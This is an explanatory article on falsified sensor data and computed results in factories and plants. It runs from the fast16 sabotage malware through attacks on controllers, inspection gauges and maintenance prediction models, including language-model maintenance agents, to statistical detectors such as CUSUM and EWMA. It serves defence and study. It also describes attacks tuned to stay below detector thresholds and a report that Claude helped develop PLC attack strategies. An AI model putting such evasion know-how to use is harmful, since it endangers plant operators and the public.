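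SentinelOne could only suggest which programs fast16 was meant to alter. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both for ordinary work such as simulating car crashes. The malware changed the program in the computer's memory as it loaded, so certain results came out too low. It did this only during simulations of nuclear weapon explosions. An engineer who tested the software on a standard crash problem would have received the right answer and might have concluded that the software was sound.

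The malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so engineers who doubted a result and repeated the simulation on another machine would have received the same wrong answer. Fast16 could alter up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that puzzled engineers had gone back to the older version, so the attackers targeted it too. This is a guess from the code, but it would explain the odd order.

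It is unclear how well the falsification was hidden. Zero Day cites David Albright, a physicist who studies Iran's nuclear programme, as saying that values 1 to 5% too low would probably not have looked unusual on a graph. Symantec found that the reduction set in gradually but could, in an extreme run, bring a value below a tenth of its true level. The malware also changed some outputs and left related ones alone, so an expert might have noticed that the figures were inconsistent.

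Stuxnet made failing machines look healthy, whereas fast16 probably made successful simulations look like failures, which would have sent engineers searching for a fault that did not exist. Before anyone had confirmed the targets, SentinelOne suggested that false results might also lead to faulty equipment. Albright doubts this, because the engineers would have noticed the poor results first. Symantec considers it unclear how users reacted, and no victim has publicly described a reaction. Albright believes the target was Iran, and Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally probably created the malware. SentinelOne presented fast16 as a forerunner of Stuxnet, but Zero Day points out that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005.

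Factories also depend on simulations, including some used to train AI controllers. A controller trained in a falsified simulation would make errors from its first day of use, even if every sensor in the factory were accurate.

### When two checks share a cause of error

Repeating a calculation on a second computer can expose errors because unrelated errors seldom produce the same wrong answer. Fast16 defeated this check by introducing the same error on both computers.

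Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first computer's result is false. Let *s* be the chance that the second computer has the same falsification if the first one does. For simplicity, assume that the second computer is sound whenever the first is, and that sound computers always agree. If the two results match, the chance that they are false is

*P*(false | match) = 0.01*s* / (0.99 + 0.01*s*)

If the second computer could not share the falsification, *s* is 0 and a match rules out a false result. A match lowers the chance of a false result from 1% to 0.1% if *s* is 0.1, but only to 0.9% if *s* is 0.9. If the malware always spreads to the second computer, *s* is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. A match then provides no information, and neither would matches from more computers on the same network.

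SentinelOne notes that verifying the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. Another computer on the same network is not separate enough, because it may share the error. A computer that has never been connected to that network would be better. A program from another manufacturer, a rough calculation by hand or a physical experiment would also be less likely to share the error. Recomputing a random sample of a model's results requires the same independence.

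Many checks in ordinary plants are less independent than they look. The operator's screen, the historian and the monthly report may all show 200 °C because they copied the value from one PLC. If each oven probe has a random error of 0.5 °C, averaging three independent probes reduces the error to about 0.29 °C (0.5/√3), but averaging three copies of one reading leaves both the error and any falsification unchanged. Two AI models trained on data from the same historian can also make the same mistake, even if different companies built them.

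### False results that pass from model to model

AI models and planning programs often work in sequence, and each one uses the previous result without checking it. Suppose a vibration model estimates that a factory press with a worn bearing can run for another 12 days, and someone changes the estimate to 120 before it reaches the maintenance planning program. The next scheduled shutdown is 45 days away, so the program doesn't book an earlier repair, and the press will probably fail before the shutdown.

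| Component | What it receives | Result from the true estimate | Result from the false estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance planner | Days of life left | Repair this week | Repair on day 45 |
| Production schedule | Date of the repair | Orders move to another press | A large order goes to this press |

Neither the planner nor the scheduling program has malfunctioned. A press can plausibly have 120 days left, so a check for impossible values would not reject the estimate. A signature would not help either if the intruder controlled the computer that runs the vibration model.

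The falsification could also be much smaller. Changing the estimate from 43 days to 47 would prevent an early repair, and if the vibration model is often wrong by five days, the change would look like ordinary error.

Each step also discards evidence. The vibration model has the full vibration record and perhaps a margin of error, the planner receives a number of days, and the production schedule receives only a date. To check that date, someone would have to trace it back to the estimate the planner received and compare that with the one the vibration model produced, if anyone had kept a copy.

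The false estimate can appear to gain support. Suppose a manager asks a language-model assistant whether the press is fit for the large order. The assistant finds a distant repair date, a full production schedule and no urgent work order, and answers yes. The three records agree because they were all derived from the figure of 120. The matching simulations had the same problem, but here the error spread through normal business software, without self-copying malware.

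The falsified result may also become training data for the model whose output it misrepresented. If the maintenance log shows that the press needed no early repair, and engineers later train the vibration model on that log, the model may learn that severe wear is harmless. Ino and colleagues showed a similar lasting effect in their cooling-fan experiment, where a detector trained on false vibration later accepted a real fault as normal.

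No attack in the table of incidents is known to have involved one AI model passing a false result to another. The press example is an inference from how factories connect their software. Its first step is credible because Fast16's developers went to great trouble to falsify a computed result.

### What changed for attackers in 2026

Building Stuxnet and fast16 required expert knowledge of both the software and the physical process. AI now makes part of that work easier. The NSA and four other agencies warn in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) that attackers are using AI to write scripts for breaking into this widely used family of industrial controllers. Manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food are among the most targeted sectors.

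The scripts look like legitimate monitoring tools and can both read and change a PLC's memory. According to the agencies, AI has greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to develop them. The agencies judge the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they do not describe any falsified readings. However, an attacker with this access could falsify readings by copying normal data from the memory and replaying it, or by overwriting a true value.

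Tests on industrial equipment support the warning. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. But to deceive an experienced operator for days, an attacker must break into a PLC and also produce readings that change as the real process would. Neither the advisory nor the reported tests show AI producing such readings in a working plant.

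Even with encryption, a plant still has to trust the network. *Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System* (Hale, 2026) describes research at the University of British Columbia on plants that exchange encrypted messages with cloud monitoring and control systems. An attacker who controls a router between them cannot read the messages, but can use their size and timing to infer when important data or commands are likely to pass, and then block a few messages.

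The researchers tested the attack on two models of a Singapore water-treatment test plant, one with software controllers and one with standard industrial hardware. The attack delayed the start of clean-water pumping by about 15 minutes in one test and kept a valve open more than nine minutes too long in another. The attack detectors they tried did not flag the interference while it was happening. Both models simulated the water and machinery, so the experiments do not establish how much damage a real plant would suffer.

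Blocking a message can leave a controller using an old reading, even if every message that does arrive is genuine. For example, if a tank was half full at the last update and has since filled up, the controller still treats it as half full. Numbering the messages would reveal that one is missing, but not whether it was blocked, because networks also lose messages by accident. The researchers suggest disguising the size and timing of messages so that important ones do not stand out, as far as industrial equipment can tolerate. They also suggest providing other routes for critical messages.

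## What do false inputs do to production decisions?

A false reading does harm through the decision based on it, and an error that ruins one decision can be harmless to another. The oven's PLC sets the heat every second, an inspection station decides once for each part, and a maintenance planner may decide once a month.

### How a control loop hides a bias

Many industrial controllers keep adjusting the machinery until the measured error disappears. In the simplest version, the PLC changes the heater power *u* each second in proportion to the gap between the set point *r* and the reading *y*:

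*u*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ + *K*(*r* − *yₖ*)

Here *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts. The power stops changing only when the reading equals the set point. Now give the sensor a constant bias *b*, so that it reports *x* + *b* when the true temperature is *x*. Ignoring noise, the oven settles where

*x* + *b* = *r*, and therefore *x* = *r* − *b*

The bias shifts the true temperature by an equal amount in the opposite direction, so the earlier offset of 2 °C left the oven at 198 °C while the screens showed 200 °C. Neither the value of *K* nor the size of the oven affects this result, as long as the loop is stable and the heater can supply the required power.

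When a bias appears suddenly, the display briefly jumps to 202 °C before the controller brings it down. A bias that grows by 0.01 °C a minute is almost invisible on the display, although it leaves the oven 4.8 °C too cold after an eight-hour shift. Heater power is then the main clue. If the oven loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and that of a 20 °C room, holding 198 °C takes 1.1% less power than holding 200 °C, but a slightly lighter load of parts could have the same effect. An attacker might also falsify the power reading. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* assumes attackers who alter several points at once to avoid simple alarms.

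Controllers that set the power only in proportion to the present error, without accumulating past ones, leave part of the bias visible. Suppose each degree of measured error eventually changes the oven's temperature by 9 °C. A bias of 2 °C then lowers the oven by 1.8 °C and leaves the display 0.2 °C too high. An AI controller may contain neither rule explicitly, but if it has learned to hold the reading at 200 °C, it will also cool the oven to 198 °C.

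*From Balance to Breach* (2025) describes a simulation of the same effect in another control loop, where a battery holds a power grid's frequency at 50 Hz. When the sensor read 0.2 Hz too high, the true frequency settled at 49.8 Hz. The researchers also added an offset to the controller's commands to the battery. That disturbed the grid only briefly, because the sensor still reported the true frequency and the controller compensated. A feedback loop can correct many false commands, but only if its measurements are true.

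The loop also recovered from brief false readings. Pulses of 2 Hz, one every 20 seconds, each briefly pushed the frequency outside its normal limits. A slowly rising false reading was worse because the frequency drifted further and further from 50 Hz. The simulation left out the inertia of a real grid, which would slow these changes.

The formula *x* = *r* − *b* applies to a loop with one sensor. With several sensors, the designer can choose how much the controller relies on each. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attacker falsifying one level reading in a system of four connected tanks. Rearranging the controller's calculations to rely more on another sensor reduced the disturbance in the two worst-affected tanks but made control of the other two slightly worse.

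### Correcting for noise

A different problem arises when a controller responds to random errors as though they were real changes. Before the parts enter the oven, a machine sprays them with paint. Suppose the coat averages 60 micrometres (µm), with a standard deviation of 2 µm from part to part, and a gauge measures every part. A program then corrects the sprayer by each full deviation, so if a part is 3 µm too thick, the program lowers the setting by 3 µm.

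This seems sensible, but the extra 3 µm was chance, and the next part would probably have been closer to 60 µm without any correction. Let *eₖ* be the chance deviation of part *k*. The program responds by shifting the setting to −*eₖ*, so the next part deviates from 60 µm by

*d*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ₊₁ − *eₖ*

The two chance deviations are independent, so their variances, each *σ*², add to 2*σ*². Correcting fully for every deviation therefore doubles the variance of a stable process and raises its standard deviation from 2 to 2.8 µm.

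An attacker can make this worse by adding noise to the gauge readings. If the false noise also has a standard deviation of 2 µm, the program corrects for that too, and the variance of the paint thickness rises to three times its original value, a standard deviation of 3.5 µm. If the program had not adjusted the sprayer, the same attack would have spoiled the measurements without changing the paint.

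Smaller corrections greatly reduce the damage. If the program corrects for only a fraction *g* of each deviation, and the false noise has variance *τ*², the variance of the paint is

*σ*² + [*g*/(2 − *g*)](*σ*² + *τ*²)

With *g* = 0.2, the standard deviation under attack is only 2.2 µm, but the program responds more slowly to real changes. If the sprayer's nozzle partly blocks, the program takes about ten parts to remove 90% of the resulting error.

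### Which parts pass inspection?

An inspection station compares a measurement with a limit, so a small bias can change the result for many parts. Suppose paint thickness is normally distributed with an average of 60 µm and a standard deviation of 2 µm, and the station rejects any part with less than 56 µm. With an accurate gauge, it rejects 2.3% of parts. If the gauge reads 2 µm low, the average reading is one standard deviation above the limit, and rejections rise to 15.9%. If it reads 2 µm high, rejections fall to 0.1% because most of the thin parts pass.

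The table gives the results for 100,000 parts. In the first four rows, the gauge has no influence on the sprayer.

| Gauge | Parts rejected | Good parts rejected | Thin parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2,275 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 2 µm low | 15,866 | 13,591 | 0 |
| Reads 2 µm high | 135 | 0 | 2,140 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 2 µm | 7,865 | about 6,400 | about 830 |
| Reads 2 µm high and also controls the sprayer | 2,275 | 0 | 13,591 |

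A gauge that reads low makes the system reject good parts, but the sudden rise in rejections would probably lead someone to check it. If the gauge reads high, the system accepts defective parts, and the falling rejection rate looks like an improvement.

The last row combines the inspection limit with the control loop. A controller that makes small corrections reduces the paint until the gauge reads 60 µm on average, when the true average is 58 µm. The station still rejects 2.3% of parts, as before, but another 13.6% pass even though they are too thin, more than six times as many as when the same false gauge was used only for inspection. A separate, accurate gauge at the inspection station would have rejected 15.9% and exposed the problem.

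In *Quality Control Tools for Cyber-Physical Security of Production Systems*, Elhabashy (2018) lists lower outgoing quality among the aims of attacks on factories and warns that attackers can design their changes to pass ordinary quality control. The shared gauge shows one way they could do this without altering the inspection program.

In visual inspection, the limit may apply to a model's confidence instead of a physical measurement. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that combines the model's confidence with the defect's severity to recommend actions to quality engineers. Suppose such a system sends a part for manual inspection when confidence is below 90%. A falsified image that lowers confidence from 95% to 85% would create extra work even if the model still identified the defect correctly.

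### False readings and remaining useful life

A maintenance model uses a long record of readings, so a false value can affect its estimates for some time. The best-known experiments use C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines. In its FD001 subset, the training data follows 100 engines until they fail, and the test data covers another 100 whose records stop before failure. Each engine has 21 sensors. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) still treats C-MAPSS as the standard benchmark.

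Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, falsified readings from three of the 21 sensors and tested three types of neural network. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in the data. The other two, LSTM and GRU, are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one reading to the next. The falsification changed a reading by at most 0.05%. It began after 130 cycles, each representing an hour of flight, and lasted either 20 cycles or until the end of the record.

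The researchers measured the root mean square error (RMSE) on the 37 test engines with long enough records. The table lists the RMSE in cycles for the most and least affected networks.

| Falsification | CNN | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Constant offset for 20 cycles | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| Random errors for 20 cycles | 46.9 | 19.3 |
| Constant offset to the end | 85.1 | 35.4 |
| Random errors to the end | 139.2 | 43.8 |

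The LSTM, which had an error of 6.1 cycles before the attack, also became much less accurate. Random errors did more damage than the constant offset, but this does not show that randomness itself is worse, because the random errors may have been larger on average. They ranged from 0.01% to 0.05% of the reading, which averages 0.03% if they were evenly spread, while the constant offset was 0.02%.

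A percentage of the whole reading can be a poor measure of an error's size. If a temperature changes by only a few tenths of a percent as an engine wears out, an error of 0.05% is a noticeable part of the signal that the model uses. On the oven, an error of 0.05% would be 0.1 °C, well below the ordinary noise.

On one engine, the false readings made the LSTM and GRU estimates jump to around 200 cycles when the engine's true remaining life was falling below 100. A planner who believed these estimates would postpone the repair. The CNN's estimate rose above its value at the start of the record, which might have aroused suspicion, since remaining life should fall as an engine runs.

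The 20-cycle attack affected that engine's estimates for more than 45 cycles. The recurrent networks used the last 80 cycles of data for each estimate, so false readings remained in the input long after the sensors had returned to normal. Mode and colleagues also tried a GRU that used 70 cycles. Its error on unaltered data was 6.9 cycles instead of 5.4, but the attacks affected it less. The most accurate model on a benchmark is therefore not always the best choice for a plant that expects false data.

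In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) used a network's internal calculations to find small changes in the readings that would increase its error. Changes calculated in one step raised the three networks' RMSE by 194% to 234%, and changes found by repeating the calculation raised it by 394% to 451%. For one engine, the CNN's estimate of remaining life fell from 132 hours to 97 with the first method and to 78 with the second. Other changes made the networks overestimate remaining life.

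These increases are smaller than some from the 2019 experiment, but the later attack was not limited to three sensors, and the researchers defined its size on a different scale. More importantly, changes calculated for one network also misled the others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the plant's own model.

Both of these experiments used simulated engines, but Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used recordings from a real fuel cell that ran on a test bench for about 1,000 hours. Their transformer model predicts the cell's falling voltage, which indicates how much useful life remains. They searched for input changes that would damage the predictions, without using the model's internals, and kept every altered value within the cell's physical limits. In one demonstration, the RMSE rose tenfold and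 *R*², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction, fell from 0.995 to 0.484.

More recent work has also made the false data simpler to apply. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a study of language-model maintenance agents, used one fixed pattern of errors for all the C-MAPSS engines, without recalculating it for each one. The pattern shifted the predicted life by 65 cycles on average, and 70% of the checks on healthy engines wrongly called for immediate maintenance.

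So newer models are also vulnerable, and attackers can do damage with less knowledge than the 2020 calculations required. But all four experiments altered recorded or simulated data, and none included a technician who might listen to the machine or question a sudden change in the estimate.

### What the errors cost

RMSE treats early and late predictions alike, but a plant pays different prices for them.

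| Result of the false reading | What the plant pays for | When someone is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A needless repair, idle time, parts with life left in them | When a technician inspects the machine |
| Missed failure | A breakdown, lost production, possibly injuries | When the machine breaks down |
| Slow wear or waste | A little extra ageing, energy or material every day | At the next calibration, or when parts wear out early |

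Arunkumar and colleagues assume that needless maintenance costs $200 and a missed failure $50,000. One missed failure then costs as much as 250 needless jobs, so a repair is worthwhile whenever the chance that it will prevent a failure is above 0.4%. The $200 excludes lost production and would be much too low for an aircraft engine. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft, points out that servicing engines at fixed intervals already discards expensive parts with useful life left. False alarms would cause the same waste, which a predictive model is supposed to prevent.

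False alarms can also cause missed failures later, because operators switch monitoring off in response to nuisance alarms (Arunkumar et al.). An attacker who wanted to hide a failing machine could therefore begin by making healthy ones look faulty.

Hu and colleagues use a scoring rule from a 2014 prediction contest that penalises predicting a failure too late more heavily than predicting it too early. A perfect prediction scores 1. The score halves for every 5% by which the model overestimates remaining life, but only for every 20% by which it underestimates it. They cite a fuel cell with 261 hours left for which a model predicted 336, which scores about 0.02. A prediction of 186 hours, which is too low by the same amount, would score 0.37. For some machines even this rule may penalise overestimates too little, because a late repair can lead to a fire or an explosion.

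Slow wear is easier to overlook because nothing fails on the day of the attack. Suppose a false reading makes a cooling system keep an electric motor 3 °C hotter than it should be. By a common rule of thumb, the motor's insulation ages twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. At 3 °C hotter, it ages 2^(3/10), or about 1.23, times as fast, so after a year it has lost an extra 84 days of life.

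By contrast, a motor that runs 30 °C too hot for ten minutes ages eight times as fast during that time, so it loses 80 minutes of life instead of ten. The temperature error is ten times as large, but the additional loss is only 70 minutes. The smaller error shortens the motor's life far more because it lasts all year.

A large error is also more likely to set off an alarm, and a control loop often recovers once the error ends. The battery study concluded that slow changes to sensor readings could be more dangerous than sudden spikes, partly because detectors respond more readily to spikes. *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations* (Katale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated gas network. The attacker anticipated the controller's response and chose false readings that would reduce deliveries without triggering the alarms.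 The network delivered less gas for a sustained period, although the deviation at any one moment was minimal.

Large, brief errors do more harm when a single wrong action causes permanent damage. In an example from *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), a false reading shows more water in a tank than there is. The controller keeps the pump running until the tank is empty, and the pump can burn out. Correcting the reading later will not repair the pump. An independent switch that stops the pump at low water would prevent the damage even when the level reading is false.

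The total cost of a lasting error depends mainly on how soon someone compares the reading with an independent reference. If technicians calibrate a sensor once a year, a constant bias that begins on a random date will last six months on average before they find it, compared with about two weeks if they calibrate monthly. The calibration must include the value that the controller or model receives, because a technician who tests only the probe will miss an error that enters after it.

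## Which tests compare readings with what the process should do?

Software can check a probe more often than technicians can calibrate it, by comparing every reading with a prediction of what the process should be doing. The difference between the two is called the residual. Some tests judge each residual separately, and others add up many small ones. The choice between them largely determines whether a bias of half a degree goes undetected for seconds or for hours.

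### Where residuals come from

The simplest model of the oven is a fixed prediction of 200 °C. This fails against a 2 °C offset inside the control loop, which leaves the reading at 200 °C and the oven at 198 °C. A better model also uses the heater power. If *x* is the oven's temperature above that of the room and *u* is the power, a linear model predicts

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *ax*ₖ + *bu*ₖ

Here *a* is slightly below 1 because the oven loses heat, and *b* is the warming per unit of power. Engineers estimate both from past data. The temperature calculated from the heater power alone is 198 °C, so the false reading leaves a residual of 2 °C. But an error of about 1% in *b* would produce the same residual, so the test is reliable only if the model is accurate.

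A *Kalman filter* reduces such errors by combining the model with the readings. Each second it does three things:

1. It predicts the temperature from its last estimate and the heater power.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new reading to get the residual.
3. It corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual.

Suppose the prediction is 200.0 °C, the reading is 200.6 °C and the fraction is 0.2. The residual is 0.6 °C and the new estimate is 200.12 °C.

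If the model is right and the sensor noise is normally distributed, the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, give the variance of the residuals as the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor noise. With a prediction variance of 0.0625 and a noise variance of 0.25, the oven's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.56 °C.

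The correction step also pulls the estimate towards false readings. With *a* = 0.99 and a correction of 0.2, a constant offset of 2 °C initially produces a residual of 2 °C, but the average residual shrinks to 0.1 °C within about 20 seconds. Engineers can keep a lasting bias visible by predicting the temperature from the heater power and other sensors, without the suspect probe.

A neural network can replace the equations. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals*, Lari (2025) trained forecasting models on past readings and used the gap between forecast and reading to estimate the injected error, which the controller then corrected for. Lari tested the method on simulated mobile robots. No formula gives the distribution of a network's residuals, so engineers have to measure it on clean data not used in training. Residuals on the training data tend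 to be too small and would make the threshold too low.

The calculations below assume an accurate prediction of 200 °C that does not depend on the suspect probe. The residuals of unfalsified readings are then normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Any bias added to the readings stays in the residuals at full size, as it does when someone falsifies the reading between the PLC and SCADA.

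### Testing one moment at a time

All the tests follow the same procedure:

1. Collect residuals while the plant is known to be healthy, and estimate their average and standard deviation.
2. Subtract that average from each new residual and divide by the standard deviation. For the oven, a reading of 200.9 °C gives a standardised residual *z* of 1.8.
3. Update the test's score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes the threshold, then investigate and restart the test.

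The tests differ in the third step. The *chi-square test* squares the residuals. For several sensors, with the residuals in a vector **r** and their normal variances and correlations in a matrix **Σ**, the score is

*Q* = **r**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**r**

For one sensor, *Q* equals *z*². If nothing is wrong, *Q* follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses this distribution to find the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. With one sensor and a rate of 0.27%, the threshold is 9, which corresponds to a limit of three standard deviations. With two sensors and the same rate, it rises to 11.8 because *Q* includes noise from both.

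The score has fewer degrees of freedom if the software also has to estimate the state of the process from the same readings. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the example of a power grid, where software fits *n* unknown quantities to *m* measurements. The fit absorbs part of the noise, so the score has *m* − *n* degrees of freedom.

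The limit of three standard deviations gives 233 false alarms a day on the oven probe. A plant with 50 such sensors would have more than 11,600 a day, too many to investigate.

Squaring makes the test sensitive to added noise. If an attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C, 18% of readings exceed the limit, so an alarm comes within about six seconds on average. But squaring also discards the sign, which is the best evidence of a small, steady bias. If ten readings have a bias of 0.5 °C, or one standard deviation, a chi-square test on the sum of the ten squared residuals detects it about 17% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. At the same false-alarm rate, a test on the average of the unsquared residuals detects it 56% of the time.

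### Adding up small errors

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals with their signs. Before adding each one, it subtracts an allowance *c*, so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *c*)

The total starts at zero and never falls below it. A second total, with −*z*ₖ in place of *z*ₖ, detects readings that are too low. Either total raises an alarm when it passes a threshold *h*. Common settings are *c* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

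The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, is an average in which older readings gradually lose weight:

*E*ₖ = *λy*ₖ + (1 − *λ*)*E*ₖ₋₁

It starts at 200 °C. With *λ* = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The average varies less than single readings do, so its limits can be closer to 200 °C. Once the test has run for a while, they are

200 ± *Lσ*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*))

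*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, uses *L* = 2.938 to match the CUSUM's false-alarm rate. With this value, the upper limit for the oven is 200.49 °C.

The table follows both tests through nine invented readings with a bias of about 0.5 °C.

| Second | Reading (°C) | Standardised residual | CUSUM | EWMA (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 200.08 |
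| 2 | 200.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 200.24 |
| 3 | 199.8 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 200.16 |
| 4 | 200.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 200.26 |
| 5 | 201.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 200.41 |
| 6 | 200.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 200.43 |
| 7 | 200.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 200.36 |
| 8 | 200.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 200.47 |
| 9 | 200.6 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 200.50 |

No single reading comes near the limit of 201.5 °C, but both tests raise an alarm at the ninth second.

The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) test does not require the engineer to choose a bias size in advance. For every possible starting time *j*, it assumes that the bias equals the average residual since then and calculates how much better this explains the data than no bias at all. The score is the best result over all starting times:

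*G*ₖ = max over *j* of (*z*ⱼ + … + *z*ₖ)² / [2(*k* − *j* + 1)]

For the nine readings, the best starting time is the first second. The residuals add up to 9.8, so the score is 9.8²/18, or 5.3, and the estimated bias is 1.09 standard deviations, or 0.54 °C. The test also estimates when the falsification began and how large it is, which would help an investigator decide which batches to recall. It needs more computation, and engineers usually find its threshold by simulation. A single reading three standard deviations from normal already scores 4.5, so the threshold has to be higher than that to give fewer false alarms than the simple limit.

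A CUSUM can give a rougher estimate. In the textbook's simulated example, the process average rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth value. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth value and estimates the new average as 55.2. This is too low because the estimate uses every value after the total was last zero, which was at the first value, and six of those values came before the change.

### How long does a bias last?

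The textbook calculates how many readings each test needs on average. Its results, converted to oven temperatures, are as follows.

| Bias | Limit of three standard deviations | CUSUM (0.5, 5) | EWMA (0.2, 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 °C | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.5 °C | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 °C | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 °C | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a bias of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the simple limit, and gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit is faster only for large errors, so many plants run both.

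The allowance determines which biases the CUSUM detects quickly. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift that the engineer most wants to detect. On average, each reading changes the total by the bias minus the allowance. With an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations, a bias of 1 standard deviation therefore adds about 0.5 per reading. If the bias is only 0.25, the total tends to fall by 0.25 per reading until it reaches zero. An alarm then requires a run of unusually high noise, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the threshold.

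With a threshold of 5, such runs are common enough that the wait is only about 140 readings. But that threshold produces 186 false alarms a day, so a real plant would have to raise it.

### Setting the threshold

An engineer can start from the number of false alarms that the staff can investigate. If the oven probe is allowed one a month and takes one reading a second, there should be an average of 2,592,000 readings (30 days' worth) between false alarms.

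For a limit on single readings, the false-alarm rate is 1 divided by that number. The normal distribution then puts the limit at 5.08 standard deviations, or 2.54 °C. The CUSUM has no exact formula of this kind, but for an allowance of 0.5 a standard approximation is

average readings between false alarms ≈ e^(*h* + 1.166) − *h* − 2.166

With *h* = 5, the formula gives 469, close to the exact value of 465. A result of 2,592,000 requires *h* = 13.6. The next table compares three tests that each give one false alarm a month.

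| Bias | Limit of 2.54 °C on single readings | CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 13.6 | CUSUM, allowance 0.125, threshold 46.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 °C | 15 days | 3.6 hours | 6 minutes |
| 0.25 °C | 5 days | 3.6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.5 °C | 12 hours | 28 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 1 °C | 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |

A bias of 0.125 °C is below the first CUSUM's allowance of 0.25 °C, so it goes undetected for hours. A bias of 0.05 °C would go undetected for about five days. The CUSUM with the smaller allowance, in the last column, detects the 0.125 °C bias in six minutes but takes longer to detect larger ones. It would also react to much smaller drifts in the probe, which are far more common than attacks.

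Adding 1 to the first CUSUM's threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and delays detection of a 0.5 °C bias by only two seconds. Limiting all 50 sensors together to one false alarm a month raises the threshold from 13.6 to 17.5 and the delay from 28 to 35 seconds. With the simple limit, achieving this false-alarm rate would raise the delay from 12 hours to several days.

A higher threshold lets an attacker who stays just below it cause more error. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) finds that the largest error an undetected attacker can cause falls in proportion to the threshold. In simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, the paper's own method of estimating the state of the process in many cases allowed a threshold a quarter below the level that rules out false alarms, without causing significantly more of them.

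When staff have reason to suspect a fault, such as just after a repair that may not have fixed it, they can restart the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. With a threshold of 5, the test then finds a bias of one standard deviation in 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

All these thresholds rely on the normal distribution far from its centre, where it fits real sensors worst. A week of clean data contains 604,800 readings, too few to check a rate of one in 2.6 million. If electrical noise causes an occasional large spike, the simple limit will give many more false alarms than the calculation predicts. The CUSUM is somewhat less sensitive to spikes because it adds up many readings, but a single spike will still trigger it if it is large enough.

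### When residuals are not independent

The standard tables also assume that each residual is independent of the one before. The SAS statistics software documentation, *EWMACHART Statement*, notes this assumption for its EWMA tables. Readings taken every second often violate this assumption, because something that warms the oven slightly, such as a gap between batches of cold parts, will still be warming it a second later.

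If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, small deviations last longer, and the CUSUM adds them up as though they were a bias. The variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be with independent residuals. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM that should give one false alarm a month would give several an hour.

Correlation between readings can also make the simple limit too tight. Many control charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring readings, and correlation makes those differences smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 29% too low. A limit meant to be three standard deviations from normal is then only 2.1 away, and false alarms rise from 233 to about 2,900 a day.

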